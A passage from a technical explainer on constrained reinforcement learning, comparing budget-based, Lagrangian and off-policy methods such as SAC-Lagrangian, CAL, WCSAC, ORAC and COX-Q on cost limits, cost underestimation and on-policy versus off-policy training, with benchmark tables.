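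This protection requires a safe way to stop. A simulator can always reset, and a slow wheeled robot can usually halt, but a drone cannot simply stop in mid-air. The rule also depends on future reward being positive. If each step carries a small negative reward, for example to encourage speed, the agent may gain by using up its budget quickly to end the episode sooner. Even with positive rewards, the deterrent weakens near the end of an episode, when little future reward remains.

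Exploration suffers differently than under Sauté RL. The untrained robot above would never get past step 250. Training doesn't waste steps after the budget is spent, but if reaching the goal takes more than 250 steps, the robot must learn to avoid cost before it ever sees the reward for reaching the goal.

OmniSafe ran all three budget methods with both PPO and TRPO. These are averages over its eight navigation tasks, with the Lagrangian versions for comparison:

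| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 32.6 | 3 |
| PPO with Sauté | 1.2 | 26.2 | 6 |
| PPO with Simmer | 1.6 | 25.8 | 4 |
| PPO with early termination | 8.8 | 23.8 | 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8.0 | 28.7 | 2 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 3.2 | 26.4 | 5 |
| TRPO with Simmer | 3.0 | 17.7 | 6 |
| TRPO with early termination | 10.2 | 23.6 | 8 |

Sauté and Simmer met the limit more often than the Lagrangian methods but earned much less reward. On all four Button tasks, their reward was negative with either algorithm, so the robots had learned almost nothing useful. Sauté PPO's average cost on CarButton1 was 52, twice the budget it was supposed to stay within in every episode.

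Early termination's costs are not comparable with those of the other methods, although it appears to be the best on both cost and reward. On several tasks its cost was 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, which suggests that the test episodes also ended when the budget ran out. The robots probably used the whole budget every time, and the figures don't show how much more cost they would have incurred if the episodes had continued. The rewards are more informative, because the robots earned them in episodes that were often cut short.

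The six running tasks give clearer evidence for these methods, since all three met the limit on every task with both PPO and TRPO. With early termination, TRPO earned a reward of 3,053 on the four-legged robot at a cost of only 0.4, so the episodes hardly ever reached the cut-off. TRPO-Lagrangian earned almost the same reward, 3,042, at a cost of 19.5. A robot can avoid these costs by running slightly slower, which it can learn without much exploration, whereas in navigation it must find a goal among the hazards.

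## Off-policy and value-based methods

Off-policy methods can learn from fewer environment steps than PPO-Lagrangian or CPO because they reuse stored experience. But the stored costs come from older policies, so their average doesn't show whether the current policy meets the cost limit. These methods therefore rely on a learned estimate of the current policy's cost.

### Constrained Q-learning

Constrained Q-learning learns two expected returns for each action a in each state s, Q_r(s, a) for reward and Q_c(s, a) for cost. The agent acts greedily, which means that it always takes the action with the highest

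Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

After a step with reward r and cost c that leads to state s′, the program moves the two values towards

r + γQ_r(s′, a′) and c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent would now choose in s′, regardless of which action it took originally, so old data remain usable. The program adjusts λ as in PPO-Lagrangian, based on the greedy policy's cost.

In the two-action example, the values are simply each action's reward and cost, so the agent always takes the risk when λ is below 0.2 and never when it is above. With a limit of 4 and a learning rate of 0.01 for λ, training can go round this cycle forever:

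| λ | Greedy action | Cost return | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Safe | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.17 | Risky | 10 | 0.23 |
| 0.23 | Safe | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.19 | Risky | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Safe | 0 | 0.21 |

The agent takes the risk in two rounds out of five, so its average cost over the cycle is 4. But each policy in the cycle has a cost of 0 or 10, so none of them takes the risk with 40% probability.

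Another greedy rule takes the action with the highest Q_r among those whose Q_c is below a threshold, so it doesn't need λ. In their evaluation of methods for safety-critical tasks, Zhang and colleagues define the best state-wise safe policy this way. In the example, only the safe action qualifies at a threshold of 4, so the agent earns 1.0 instead of 1.8. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. If γ is 0.99 and an unsafe step costs 1, this excludes any action that is certain to lead to an unsafe step within the next 229 steps. A threshold this strict makes sense for avoiding collisions, but it wastes a cost allowance that the designer meant the agent to use.

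### Mixing policies

The classical repair is to keep two greedy policies and draw one of them at random at the start of each episode. If their cost returns are C_high and C_low, the probability of drawing the costlier one should be

w = (d − C_low) / (C_high − C_low)

In the example, this is 4 / 10 = 0.4, which recovers the optimum. With a single limit and finitely many states and actions, two deterministic policies are always enough.

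The weight w is only as accurate as the two cost estimates. If the program estimates the risky policy's cost at 8 instead of 10, it sets w to 0.5 and the true cost return is 5. The designer should therefore measure both policies' costs on fresh episodes. Lu and colleagues' objection to mixtures also applies, because any single draw may select a policy that far exceeds the limit.

Alternatively, the agent can randomise within each state and choose actions with probabilities that depend on their values. With a temperature T, the probability of the risky action becomes

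p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 10λ) / T))

At T = 0.1, p is 0.4 when λ is about 0.204, so a single policy now gives the right mix. Lower temperatures require a more precise λ. At T = 0.1, p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as λ rises from 0.178 to 0.222, and at T = 0.01 the same drop happens over a range of λ ten times narrower.

### SAC-Lagrangian

Soft actor-critic (SAC) builds this kind of randomness into training by adding a bonus for it to the reward, with T as the bonus's weight. It also trains an actor, so it can handle continuous controls such as motor torques, where a program cannot compare every possible action. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and λ. One round of training goes as follows:

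1. Act with the current policy and store each state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer.
2. Draw a random batch, typically of 256 steps, from the buffer.
3. Adjust the actor so that its actions score higher on Q_r − λQ_c plus the randomness bonus.
4. Move two reward critics towards r plus γ times the lower of their two predictions for the next state, including the bonus.
5. Move the cost critic towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy.
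6. Update the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(average Q_c − d)), where the average is over the batch.
7. Move the slowly changing copies of the critics, which supply the predictions in steps 4 and 5, a small way towards the latest versions.

The cost critic predicts a discounted sum of costs, so the cost limit d has to be discounted too. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) allows 10 unsafe steps in a 400-step navigation episode and uses γ = 0.975, so d is 1.0. Its replay buffer holds a million steps, or 2,500 such episodes.

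Step 6 makes the method far more sensitive to errors in cost than to errors in reward. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that wrong reward values can still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly, but the program compares the cost value with an absolute limit. Suppose the cost critic's predictions are all 0.5 too low. The actor's gradient doesn't change, because a constant shift affects all actions equally. But λ stops rising when the true discounted cost is 1.5 instead of 1.0. If the unsafe steps are evenly spread, the robot has 15 of them per episode instead of 10.

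The average in step 6 can be wrong even when the critic is accurate, because it is taken over states that older policies visited, and the current policy may visit more dangerous ones.

### Why the cost estimate is too low

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 2, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate predicts a cost of 1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Each action's errors average zero, but choosing the minimum favours estimates that are too low. The bias grows with the number of actions.

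An actor can cause the same underestimation without an explicit minimum, because whenever λ is positive it moves towards actions with low estimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, show this by adapting an argument about reward estimates. They compare policy A, the result of a small update that lowers the true cost most, with policy B, the result of the same update applied to the estimated cost. B's estimated cost is at most A's, because B's update lowers the estimate most. If the estimate for A is not too high on average, it is at most A's true cost, which is at most B's true cost. So the estimate for B, the policy the agent uses, is too low or at best correct.

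Bootstrapping, which means training a critic on its own predictions for the next state, then spreads the error. If choosing low estimates takes 0.01 off the predicted cost at every step, the total error approaches

0.01 × γ / (1 − γ) = 0.99

at γ = 0.99. The benchmark's limit of 25 corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5, so this small bias conceals about 40% of the allowance.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian on two tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often broke the limit. Wu and colleagues expect old data to make the errors larger, but their measurement doesn't separate this effect from that of minimising the estimated cost.

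Old data cannot be the whole explanation, however. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for two on-policy methods, CPO and PID control of λ, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, and found that their critics also consistently underestimated the cost. To correct this, they propose MICE, which stores recent unsafe states in a memory and adds an artificial cost when the agent comes close to one of them. Simply adding a fixed amount to the cost estimates lowered reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so it matters where a method raises the estimate as well as by how much.

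### CAL: a margin for disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues' own remedy is conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL). It trains several cost critics, four or six in their experiments, on the same data but from different starting weights. Both the actor and λ then use an upper confidence bound:

mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation

Suppose six critics predict 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and the limit is 2.5. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The bound is 2.13 with k = 0.5, so λ falls, but 2.52 with k = 2, so λ rises. Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 on all tasks but one. Larger values generally lowered the cost, but values that were too large also limited the reward. With k = 0, the final policies exceeded the limit on two of the Button tasks.

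The critics' disagreement reveals only errors they don't share. If all six learn the same underestimate from the same data, the standard deviation is small and the bound is also too low. This may have happened early in training on PointButton2, where the bound did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute the low bound to the rarity of unsafe steps, which makes costs hard to learn.

CAL combines the bound with an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty responds to the current violation. The actor weights cost by

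max(0, λ + c(bound − d))

where c is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.5 and c = 10, the weight is 1.5 if the bound is 0.1 over the limit and 0 if it is 0.1 under. This keeps the policy close to one solution, so the new data concentrate there and the critics come to agree. The bound then approaches the true cost, and the policy can use more of its allowance. Without the penalty, the cost oscillated severely. The right strength varied between tasks, from 10 on most of them to 1,000 on two of the running robots.

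CAL also makes heavy use of each observation, running 20 rounds of updates per environment step on most tasks. When Wu and colleagues increased the rounds of updates for other off-policy methods, reward improved but compliance with the cost limit did not. Li and colleagues, however, reduced CAL's updates to one round per step on tasks with costs of 0 or 1, where they found that frequent updates quickly made the policy too cautious. In Wu and colleagues' running tasks, the cost was the robot's speed, which gives the critic a signal at every step.

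### WCSAC: a critic for the tail

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the expected cost with the average of the worst outcomes. Its cost critic predicts a mean μ and a variance v for each action. If costs follow a normal distribution, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is

μ + √v × φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.1 the factor after √v is 1.75, so a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 3.75. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* and *GIN* (2022), a paper on automated driving, both describe this version of the critic.

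WCSAC's formula resembles CAL's bound, but its standard deviation measures the variation between outcomes, which remains however much the agent learns, rather than the disagreement between critics, which more data can remove. WCSAC therefore enforces a stricter constraint and corrects for cost underestimation only as a side effect.

The stricter constraint still misses some of the risk, because the critic models only what may happen after the agent has chosen an action and leaves out the randomness of the choice itself. In the two-action example, the cost is certain once the agent has chosen, so v is zero for both actions. Averaged over the policy's choices, the tail estimate therefore equals the expected cost, and WCSAC allows p = 0.4. At that p, the worst tenth of episodes all cost 10, which exceeds the limit of 4.

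*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC adjusts its penalty weight λ using the critic's own estimate of risk, so the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution early in training. Wu and colleagues also found WCSAC's variance estimate less stable in practice than the spread of an ensemble.

Tetteh and Fleming retested WCSAC on four running tasks. On two of them, the worst tenth of episodes stayed within a cost limit of 25 in all three training runs. But they fixed λ at 5, so the limit did not affect training. Their results show that penalising the predicted cost tail can keep the worst episodes safe, but they do not show that WCSAC can meet a chosen limit.

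Later versions no longer model costs with a normal distribution. Their critics predict quantiles, such as the costs that 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes stay below, and average the highest quantiles.

### ORAC: exploring where costs are uncertain

A cautious agent that overestimates the cost of a route can end up avoiding it and never collecting the data that would correct the estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5 on the worst 5% of outcomes. A short path usually costs 2, but costs 20 when a guard is present. A long path always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which would meet a limit of 5 on expected cost, but it breaks the tail limit because its worst 5% of outcomes cost 20.

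SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short path, which is correct when the limit is on expected cost. WCSAC should have learned the long path but did so in only six of ten runs, and in only three of ten when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it could take neither path.

Optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC) keeps WCSAC's training but gathers data with a separate exploration policy. At each step it shifts the average action in the direction that most improves

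optimistic reward − weight × optimistic tail cost

The optimistic reward is the critics' mean reward estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the optimistic cost is their mean cost estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The agent therefore tries actions that might turn out well, but a bound limits how far its exploration policy can differ from the learned one. The weight on cost starts at λ and falls when the optimistic cost is below the limit. ORAC found the long path in all ten runs of one set and eight of ten in another, although the maze also contained a small extra reward to draw agents towards that path.

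The gains on Safety-Gymnasium were smaller. These are averages over ten runs, for a limit of 10 that WCSAC and ORAC apply to the worst half of outcomes:

| Method | PointGoal1: reward | Average cost | Worst half | PointButton1: reward | Average cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
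| ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

SAC-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit in both tasks, which is consistent with its critic underestimating cost. The tail critics reduced the average cost by about two thirds and the reward by at most 5%. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are mostly within the variation between runs.

### COX-Q: exploring within the limit

ORAC assumes that uncertain costs will be low while it explores, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safe exploration. Li and colleagues developed COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning) to try to keep optimistic exploration within the cost limit. Despite its name, COX-Q is an actor-critic method based on SAC.

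COX-Q first chooses a direction for exploration. Where the predicted cost is within the limit, it follows the reward alone, though the paper's pseudo-code keeps the cost term. Where the predicted cost exceeds the limit, it combines reward and cost as ORAC does, then removes any part of the direction that would raise cost or lower reward. Suppose a robot's speed and steering both affect its reward, but only speed affects its cost. If the combined direction would increase both by 1, COX-Q drops the change in speed and keeps the change in steering.

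It then sets the size of the shift. If the predicted cost is 0.2 below the limit and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, the shift can be at most 0.4. If the cost is already over the limit and would rise further, there is no shift. The largest permitted shift also shrinks when the average cost of recently stored data exceeds the limit, so control relies partly on measured costs instead of the critic.

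For value learning, COX-Q pools the quantiles that several critics predict and discards some of the lowest cost quantiles and some of the highest reward quantiles. If the pooled cost quantiles are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7, their mean is 2.0. Discarding the two lowest raises the mean to 2.5. On navigation tasks, where costs and large rewards are rare, discarding too many quantiles slowed learning, so Li and colleagues kept all of them and used a tail estimate like WCSAC's.

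On tasks where robots run under a speed limit, the exploration rule worked as intended. ORAC-style exploration raised the cost of gathering data, while COX-Q kept it close to or below the limit. The test cost fell almost to zero. (The paper gives this limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another, and the humanoid robot never ran fast enough to incur any cost.)

The rule made little difference on navigation tasks. Reward and cost pulled the action in conflicting directions less than 10% of the time early in training, so COX-Q explored much as ORAC did. The critics also underestimated cost early on, and both training and test costs exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when unsafe events are rare, underestimating cost is a bigger obstacle than exploration.

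### Safe in tests, unsafe while gathering data

The policy that gathers data generally differs from the one the designer evaluates. A Q-learning agent usually explores by taking random actions some of the time. Suppose the agent in the two-action example has learned to always choose the safe action, but picks at random in 10% of episodes. It then takes the risky action in 5% of episodes, so the average cost during data collection is 0.5. If the limit is 0.1, the learned policy would meet it when evaluated, even though the average cost during data collection was five times the limit.

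SAC-Lagrangian has no safeguard against extra cost from a separate exploration policy. Its λ depends on the predicted cost of the learned policy, so the extra cost doesn't directly raise the penalty. Test costs don't show it, so Wu and colleagues report training and test costs separately, which is good practice for any off-policy method.

Li and colleagues' driving experiments show how far the two can diverge. A simulated car had to overtake on a highway, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction. Adding up the three scenarios gives:

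| Method | Crashes and road departures in training | The same in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC, with COX-Q's critics | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

ORAC had twice as many unsafe events as SAC-Lagrangian in training but about half as many in testing. CAL had the fewest in training, including fewer than COX-Q. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

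All the methods far exceeded the cost limit. Each unsafe event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 138 events in 6,000 episodes, 23 times the allowed rate. Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment based on recent costs because the policy stayed over the limit throughout training and the adjustment would have ended exploration.

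The gap matters most when a fixed policy gathers data from real users for a long time. Wu and colleagues tested CAL on an advertising platform that sets bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on spending. The policy could change only once a week. In the last two weeks of the four-week test, CAL had the lowest rate of missed targets of the methods tested, but it was still 17% to 18%.

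Offline training avoids new violations by learning from a fixed dataset. The agent cannot correct its critic by trying an action, so it has to stay close to the behavior policy, the one that produced the data. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) bound the learned policy's cost by the behavior policy's cost plus a term that grows with the difference between the two policies. They write that this guarantees at least the behavior policy's level of safety. But with γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1 per step and a KL divergence of 0.01, the extra term is at least as large as the one in CPO's bound, so this bound doesn't exclude any possible cost either.

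## Is on-policy constrained training harder?

A common claim is that on-policy constrained training, with PPO-Lagrangian as the usual example, is harder than value-based training. The claim mixes two differences, because PPO discards its data and also trains an actor. "Harder" is vague too, and can refer to at least five things:

- whether the final policy meets the cost limit
- how many environment steps training takes
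- how many unsafe events happen during training
- how accurately the program knows the current policy's cost
- how steady λ is

A method can do badly on one of these and well on another. Almost all published comparisons are between on-policy and off-policy actor-critics, so they test the effect of discarding data, not of having an actor.

### Arguments on both sides

In the two-action example, trying each action once shows that the risky one costs 10 and the safe one costs nothing. An off-policy method that stores these two results can calculate any policy's expected cost, 10p, without running another episode. PPO-Lagrangian, which is on-policy, has to estimate each new policy's cost from new episodes. At p = 0.4, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 1.1. After the update, PPO-Lagrangian discards those episodes and collects 20 more.

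Rare dangers make the waste worse. If the agent takes a risky action in 1% of episodes, 82% of 20-episode batches contain no new information about that action's cost. Ray and colleagues concluded that model-free methods without a replay buffer are fundamentally limited in how far they can reduce harm during training, because the agent has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They considered methods with a memory or a model of the environment more promising. The weights of the policy and the cost critic still keep some information from earlier batches, but later updates can overwrite it.

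A replay buffer also lets an algorithm use each step many more times. In the navigation experiments of Li and colleagues, the off-policy methods made one update per environment step on a random batch of 256 stored steps, so each stored step entered about 256 updates on average. PPO with ten passes over each batch uses each step ten times.

On-policy methods also adjust λ less often. With batches of 30,000 steps, as in Ray and colleagues' experiments, a run of 10 million steps has only 333 adjustments.

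The last argument that on-policy constrained training is harder is that each update changes which states the agent visits. Data gathered before the update no longer reflect the agent's behaviour, so on-policy methods have to collect more. But the same argument counts against off-policy methods, whose stored data come from many older policies. Reusing those data reduces the need for new data, but they match the agent's current behaviour less closely.

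On-policy data come from the policy that has to meet the limit, so the average cost of the latest episodes is a fair estimate of that policy's cost, even if the critic is poor. As long as tests sample actions in the same way as training, training and test costs also match, so the designer sees a violation when it happens. Li and colleagues add that on-policy training lets methods such as CPO enforce the limit within each update. Even Wu and colleagues, who developed the off-policy method CAL, write that off-policy methods are less suitable for primal-dual training because their value estimates contain errors.

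### Does the final policy meet the limit?

Li and colleagues write that most safe reinforcement learning methods are on-policy, and that off-policy ones struggle to meet cost limits both while gathering data and after training. They cite the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence.

The benchmark's own figures only partly support this. OmniSafe's results page *Off-Policy Algorithms* covers SAC, DDPG and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), each with the plain λ update and with PID control, on ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was within the limit in 41 of the 60 combinations. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on nine of the ten tasks.

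Eight of these tasks also appear in the library's on-policy results. PPO-Lagrangian trained for 10 million steps on all of them:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: steps | Reward | Cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 3 million | 21.5 | 19.2 | 13.0 | 25.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 3 million | 10.8 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 21.7 |
| Ant | 1 million | 1,897 | 5.7 | 3,262 | 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,834 | 0.0 | 2,946 | 3.4 |
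| Hopper | 1 million | 963 | 20.2 | 962 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 3 million | 5,940 | 17.6 | 6,624 | 5.9 |
| Swimmer | 1 million | 11 | 22.7 | 65 | 28.0 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 2,676 | 30.7 | 2,982 | 13.5 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of the eight tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on six, although PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by less than 1 on one of the other two. Across all the methods that adjust λ, however, the five on-policy versions met the limit in 32 of 40 combinations of method and task (80%), and the six off-policy versions in 31 of 48 (65%). The on-policy versions trained for three to ten times as many steps, which may explain their lead.

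Costs also varied widely around these averages. SAC-Lagrangian's cost on Swimmer averaged 22.7 with a standard deviation of 32.1. Since costs cannot be negative, some evaluations must have had a cost of about 50 or more. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarGoal1 varied just as much. The off-policy results also do not include the Button tasks or the level 2 Goal tasks, on which most on-policy methods exceeded the limit.

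Two other comparisons differ on how well on-policy methods keep to the cost limit. Wu and colleagues tested CAL against five on-policy methods, including RCPO, IPO, CRPO and CUP, on Safety Gym tasks and robots with speed limits. The on-policy methods trained for 5 million steps, and none met the limit on every task. In Li and colleagues' navigation tests, the on-policy methods kept to the limit of 10 but earned much lower returns than the off-policy methods.

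The claim fails on this first point because on-policy methods stay within their cost limits about as often as off-policy actor-critics, or somewhat more often when they have plenty of training steps.

### How many steps does training take?

The claim holds here. On five of the eight tasks in the table above, SAC-Lagrangian came within 15% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward or exceeded it, with at most 30% of the steps. It earned much less on Ant and Swimmer. OmniSafe trained the off-policy methods for 3 million steps instead of 1 million on the more random tasks, because the critics needed the extra data to become accurate. Data reuse therefore saves fewer steps when costs are hard to predict.

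Wu and colleagues found a clearer advantage. On each task, CAL needed far fewer steps to reach a reward comparable to that of the task's best on-policy method. IPO's reward was higher than CAL's on several Safety Gym tasks but clearly lower on the robots with speed limits. The comparison somewhat favored CAL, because Wu and colleagues adjusted the strength of its quadratic penalty for some of the robots and mostly ran the other methods with the default settings of existing code.

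Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with four on-policy methods (CUP, RCPO, Simmer and PID control of λ) on four robots with speed limits and five navigation tasks, using ten runs per method. COX-Q learned faster than all of them on the speed-limited robots, and its test cost fell well below the limit, while theirs did not. The difference in test cost is partly due to how COX-Q explores. Its exploration policy brings the cost up to the limit during training, so the learned policy has a lower cost when tested without the extra exploration. An on-policy agent has only one policy, which gains reward by letting its cost rise to the limit.

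All the on-policy methods in these tests used the settings OmniSafe recommends for runs of a million steps, a tenth as long as those in its main on-policy benchmark. Such short runs favor methods that reuse data, so the low on-policy returns on the navigation tasks reflect how slowly on-policy methods learn, not how well they would eventually do.

### How many unsafe events happen along the way?

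The number of unsafe steps in training is the total number of steps times the cost rate. Suppose PPO needs 10 million steps at the benchmark's permitted rate of 0.025, and SAC needs 1 million at twice that rate. PPO then takes 250,000 unsafe steps and SAC takes 50,000, even though SAC exceeds the limit throughout training.

In *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*, Kuznetsov argues for counting total cost. He argues that off-policy algorithms suit constrained problems better because they need fewer samples and so incur fewer safety penalties. In a benchmark of six off-policy algorithms and 30 Safety-Gymnasium environments, Kuznetsov reports that they achieved better safety metrics than on-policy algorithms at the same level of performance. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate but acknowledge that it is an imperfect way to compare runs of very different lengths, because averaging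 over a long run can hide a dangerous start.

The driving experiments of Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty because every method had the same 512,000 steps. The on-policy method was PPO with PID control of λ. At an intersection without traffic lights, the results were:

| Method | Collisions in 2,000 test runs | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID control | 183 | 4,969 |
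| SAC-Lagrangian | 33 | 1,755 |
| CAL | 23 | 739 |
| COX-Q | 12 | 1,123 |

During training, PPO's car crashed or left the road about once every 100 steps (25 seconds of driving), while CAL's did about once every three minutes.

PPO also did worst in the other two scenarios. On the highway, where the car had to overtake, it had 331 collisions in testing, compared with 194 for SAC-Lagrangian. This gap is smaller, and Li and colleagues point out that the simulated traffic there changes lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions hard for any method to avoid. At the T-junction, PPO had 195 collisions and SAC-Lagrangian had 55. However, SAC-Lagrangian committed 42 serious traffic violations over the three scenarios, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, while PPO committed 15.

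These large differences come from a single run per method and scenario. If the driving runs used OmniSafe's batch size for short runs, 2,048 steps, PPO updated the policy and λ only 250 times. Li and colleagues also chose several of the off-policy settings specifically for driving, while PPO's came from a benchmark with much smaller networks and different tasks. The experiment is good evidence that PPO is a poor choice when training is limited to half a million steps, but it doesn't show how PPO would compare after 10 million.

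Navigation gave the opposite result. The on-policy methods stayed within the cost limit, while the off-policy ones exceeded it early in training because they underestimated costs. The difference may arise because a navigating robot that has learned little can stay safe by hardly moving, whereas PPO's half-trained car kept driving, with none of its 6,000 test runs timing out.

In Wu and colleagues' advertising test, CUP, an on-policy method, came second to CAL in both of the last two weeks, even though the program trained on stored records, which should favour off-policy methods. CUP had higher payments and fewer missed targets than the three off-policy methods other than CAL. In the final week, advertisers missed their targets 17.3% of the time with CAL, 19.5% with CUP and between 20.5% and 23.1% with the others. Being off-policy was evidently not enough to beat CUP without CAL's correction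 for underestimated cost.

On-policy training is therefore likely to cause more unsafe events in total when the task requires a lot of learning, though its cost rate can still be lower, as it was in navigation. A designer who cares about the total may reasonably choose a different method from one who has to keep every policy within the limit.

### The cost estimate and the steadiness of λ

Cost is easier to estimate in on-policy training, as long as unsafe events happen often enough to be counted. Gao and colleagues found that on-policy critics, like off-policy ones, underestimate cost. Underestimation changes the cost level at which λ stops rising in SAC-Lagrangian, but not in PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ from measured costs.

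Measured costs are too noisy to be useful when unsafe events are very rare. If events happen independently, with an average of q per episode, the average measured over n episodes has a relative standard error of about 1 / √(nq). The limit in the driving experiments allowed one event in 1,000 episodes. At that rate, a batch of 20 episodes has a relative error of about 700%, and 98% of such batches contain no events. Reducing the error to 20% would take 25,000 episodes. With up to 240 steps per episode, a single estimate could take 6 million steps, 12 times the length of the training run.

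An off-policy critic can learn from every event in its buffer, but rare events can still make its estimates inaccurate, as Li and colleagues' navigation tests showed. COX-Q's error shrank towards zero as training went on, but the other off-policy methods were too cautious or unstable. Rare events thus make the on-policy estimate noisy and the off-policy estimate biased. The designer can see noise in the spread between batches, but can detect bias only by comparing the critic's predictions with the measured costs of new episodes.

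The evidence on λ favours neither on-policy nor off-policy training. Off-policy methods can update λ without waiting for a full batch. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, the discounted limit was 1.0 and the learning rate of λ was 0.0005. If the critic predicts a cost of 2.0 and λ changes at every step by the plain update, λ rises by 0.2 within one 400-step episode. PPO-Lagrangian with batches of 20,000 steps changes λ only once every 50 such episodes. However, the critic needs time to learn the new policy's cost, so the faster off-policy updates may use an out-of-date estimate.

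No published test isolates the effect of data reuse on λ. The nearest comparison is an incidental one in Zhang and colleagues' work on ADRC, where PPO with the plain update was over the limit on RacecarGoal somewhat more often than DDPG. The two algorithms differ in too many other ways for this gap to show the effect of data reuse.

### What about value-based methods?

None of these comparisons tests the claim in its original form, because SAC, DDPG, TD3, CAL, COX-Q and the on-policy methods all have an actor. This is partly because the benchmark robots have continuous controls, which do not suit a purely value-based agent.

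Like SAC, a constrained DQN should need fewer steps than PPO, because it uses the same kind of replay buffer. It should also underestimate cost at least as badly as SAC, because it explicitly picks the action that looks best. These are predictions from how the algorithms work, not measured results.

When the best policy has to be random, a greedy value-based method has more difficulty meeting the cost limit than PPO or SAC. It needs a mixture of policies, whereas PPO and SAC can learn the right action probabilities directly.

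A fair test would train PPO, a discrete version of SAC, DQN and Sarsa on a task with a few discrete actions. PPO and Sarsa are on-policy, and PPO and SAC have actors, so comparing the four would separate the effect of on-policy training from the effect of having an actor. All four would need the same limit, the same rule for setting λ from measured costs, and the same number of steps, with results reported at several points during training. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that constrained PPO is harder to train than a constrained value-based method is a guess based on results with SAC.

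### Choosing between on-policy and off-policy training

In most cases, the choice between on-policy and off-policy training should depend on how long each step takes. A real robot that acts ten times a second needs 28 hours for a million steps and almost 12 days for 10 million. At that speed, an off-policy method that corrects for underestimated cost, such as CAL or COX-Q, is the better starting point. In a fast simulator, the extra steps for on-policy training take little time, and PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO with PID control is simpler and relies less on an accurate critic.

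The type of cost can change this choice. When the cost is informative at every step, as with speed or power, the cost critic learns quickly and data reuse works well. When the cost is 0 or 1, the designer should calculate how many unsafe events a batch would contain if the policy were exactly at the limit. At the benchmark's limit of 25 per episode, a batch of 20 episodes contains about 500 unsafe steps, which is plenty for an on-policy estimate. If the expected number is below one, neither approach can measure compliance from a batch, and the designer needs larger batches or a more frequent warning signal.

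Warning signals can hurt final performance. Li and colleagues used the time left before a possible collision as the cost for their simulated car. The car learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the simple cost for actual accidents. They suggest that such measures cover only some kinds of danger and may restrict what the agent explores.

The choice of method also depends on when the limit applies. If every policy must meet the limit during training, and training starts from a safe policy, an on-policy method with bounded updates, such as C-TRPO, is the natural choice because it measures the cost of the policy being run. If the aim is to limit total accidents, an off-policy method may do better even at a higher cost rate, but it needs controlled exploration, such as COX-Q's.

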